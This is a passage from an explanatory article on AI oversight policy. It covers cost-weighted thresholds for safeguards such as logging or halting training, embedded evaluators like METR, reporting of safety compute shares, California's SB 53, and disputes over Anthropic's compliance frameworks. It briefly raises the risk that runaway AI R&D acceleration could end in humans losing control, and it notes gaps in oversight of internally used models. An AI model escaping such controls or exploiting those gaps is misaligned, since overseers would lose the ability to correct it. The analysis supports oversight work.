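If the chance of a crossing is 40%, a company should act if missing one would be more than 1.5 times as harmful as a false alarm. A company that waits until the whole 95% interval is above 2 acts only when the probability is at least 97.5%, which makes sense only if a false alarm is about 39 times as harmful as a missed crossing. A company that acts unless the whole interval is below 2 assumes the reverse, that a missed crossing is about 39 times as harmful as a false alarm, because it acts at any probability above 2.5%.

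M differs a great deal between safeguards, so using the same cutoff probability for all of them would make little sense. Keeping logs of development work costs little and could be very useful after a crossing. If M is 99 for logging, the company should start logging once the probability of a crossing reaches 1%. Stopping all training costs far more, and if M is 1, the company should do it only above 50%. At 40%, the company would keep logs but continue training.

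People who fear that a runaway acceleration could end in humans losing control of AI would set M far higher when deciding whether to halt training. If M is 19, a 5% chance of a crossing would be enough to justify a halt. Others think a halt would mostly help less careful competitors, so they would demand much stronger evidence. The two groups could agree that the chance of a crossing is 40% and still disagree about what Anthropic should do, so a company that announces a verdict should also explain how harmful it thinks each kind of mistake would be.

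### Embedded evaluators and duties to report

In September, Amodei proposed that leading AI companies admit embedded evaluators, and named METR as a suitable organisation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported the idea. According to ETV Bharat, McCandlish says METR's work on acceleration began well before this commitment and is separate from it. The October review of misalignment risk also took place under older terms, and Jurkovic and colleagues expect the terms of METR's future work to be different.

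An evaluator already inside the company could notice an unusually capable model within weeks. But if the company can veto what evaluators publish, as Anthropic could in October, outsiders can't tell whether evaluators' silence means they found nothing. At a minimum, evaluators would need the right to publish their verdict on whether the model has crossed the threshold, and the probability that it has, even if the company removed all their reasoning. They would also need protection against losing access because of an unwelcome verdict.

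Regular reporting would give outsiders less detail but make companies easier to compare. Anthropic argues that other developers could publish measures like its R&D Automation Index, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. It also reported that safety work received about 6% of its computing power for AI research during one week in July, and about 12% of the computing power for research done by AI. If every developer published these shares each quarter, people could see whether safety research kept its share as automation increased.

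Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standard methods for such measures, and that using AI to evaluate work done by AI is risky. Without common definitions, companies could differ on whether to count security engineering as safety work. A law requiring companies to report these figures would therefore have to specify how to calculate each one, and someone would have to check a sample of the underlying records.

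In the United States, the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety, Scripps News reports. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September provides for outside auditors, but it is voluntary.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, goes further in some respects. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. But the companies still write their own thresholds, and the law doesn't require an outside audit of their findings. Amodei says Anthropic played a key role in the law and argued for a stronger version.

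Calvin accuses Anthropic of weakening its obligations by writing a separate "frontier compliance framework" alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. He says this framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. That would be a serious gap for automated research, because a model can speed up the development of the next one even if nobody outside the company uses it. Amodei defends both the separate framework and the changes to the policy as necessary for flexibility.

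Anthropic has also shared a draft federal bill with Congress that would override significant parts of state law. Calvin argues that the bill would make it extremely hard for the government to block the development or deployment of an AI system. Amodei accepts that the company could have handled the matter better, and points out that he called in June for the government to have the power to block model releases. But that power would do little about models that a company keeps for its own research. A law that covered those models would have to require companies to report on a model when their researchers start using it.
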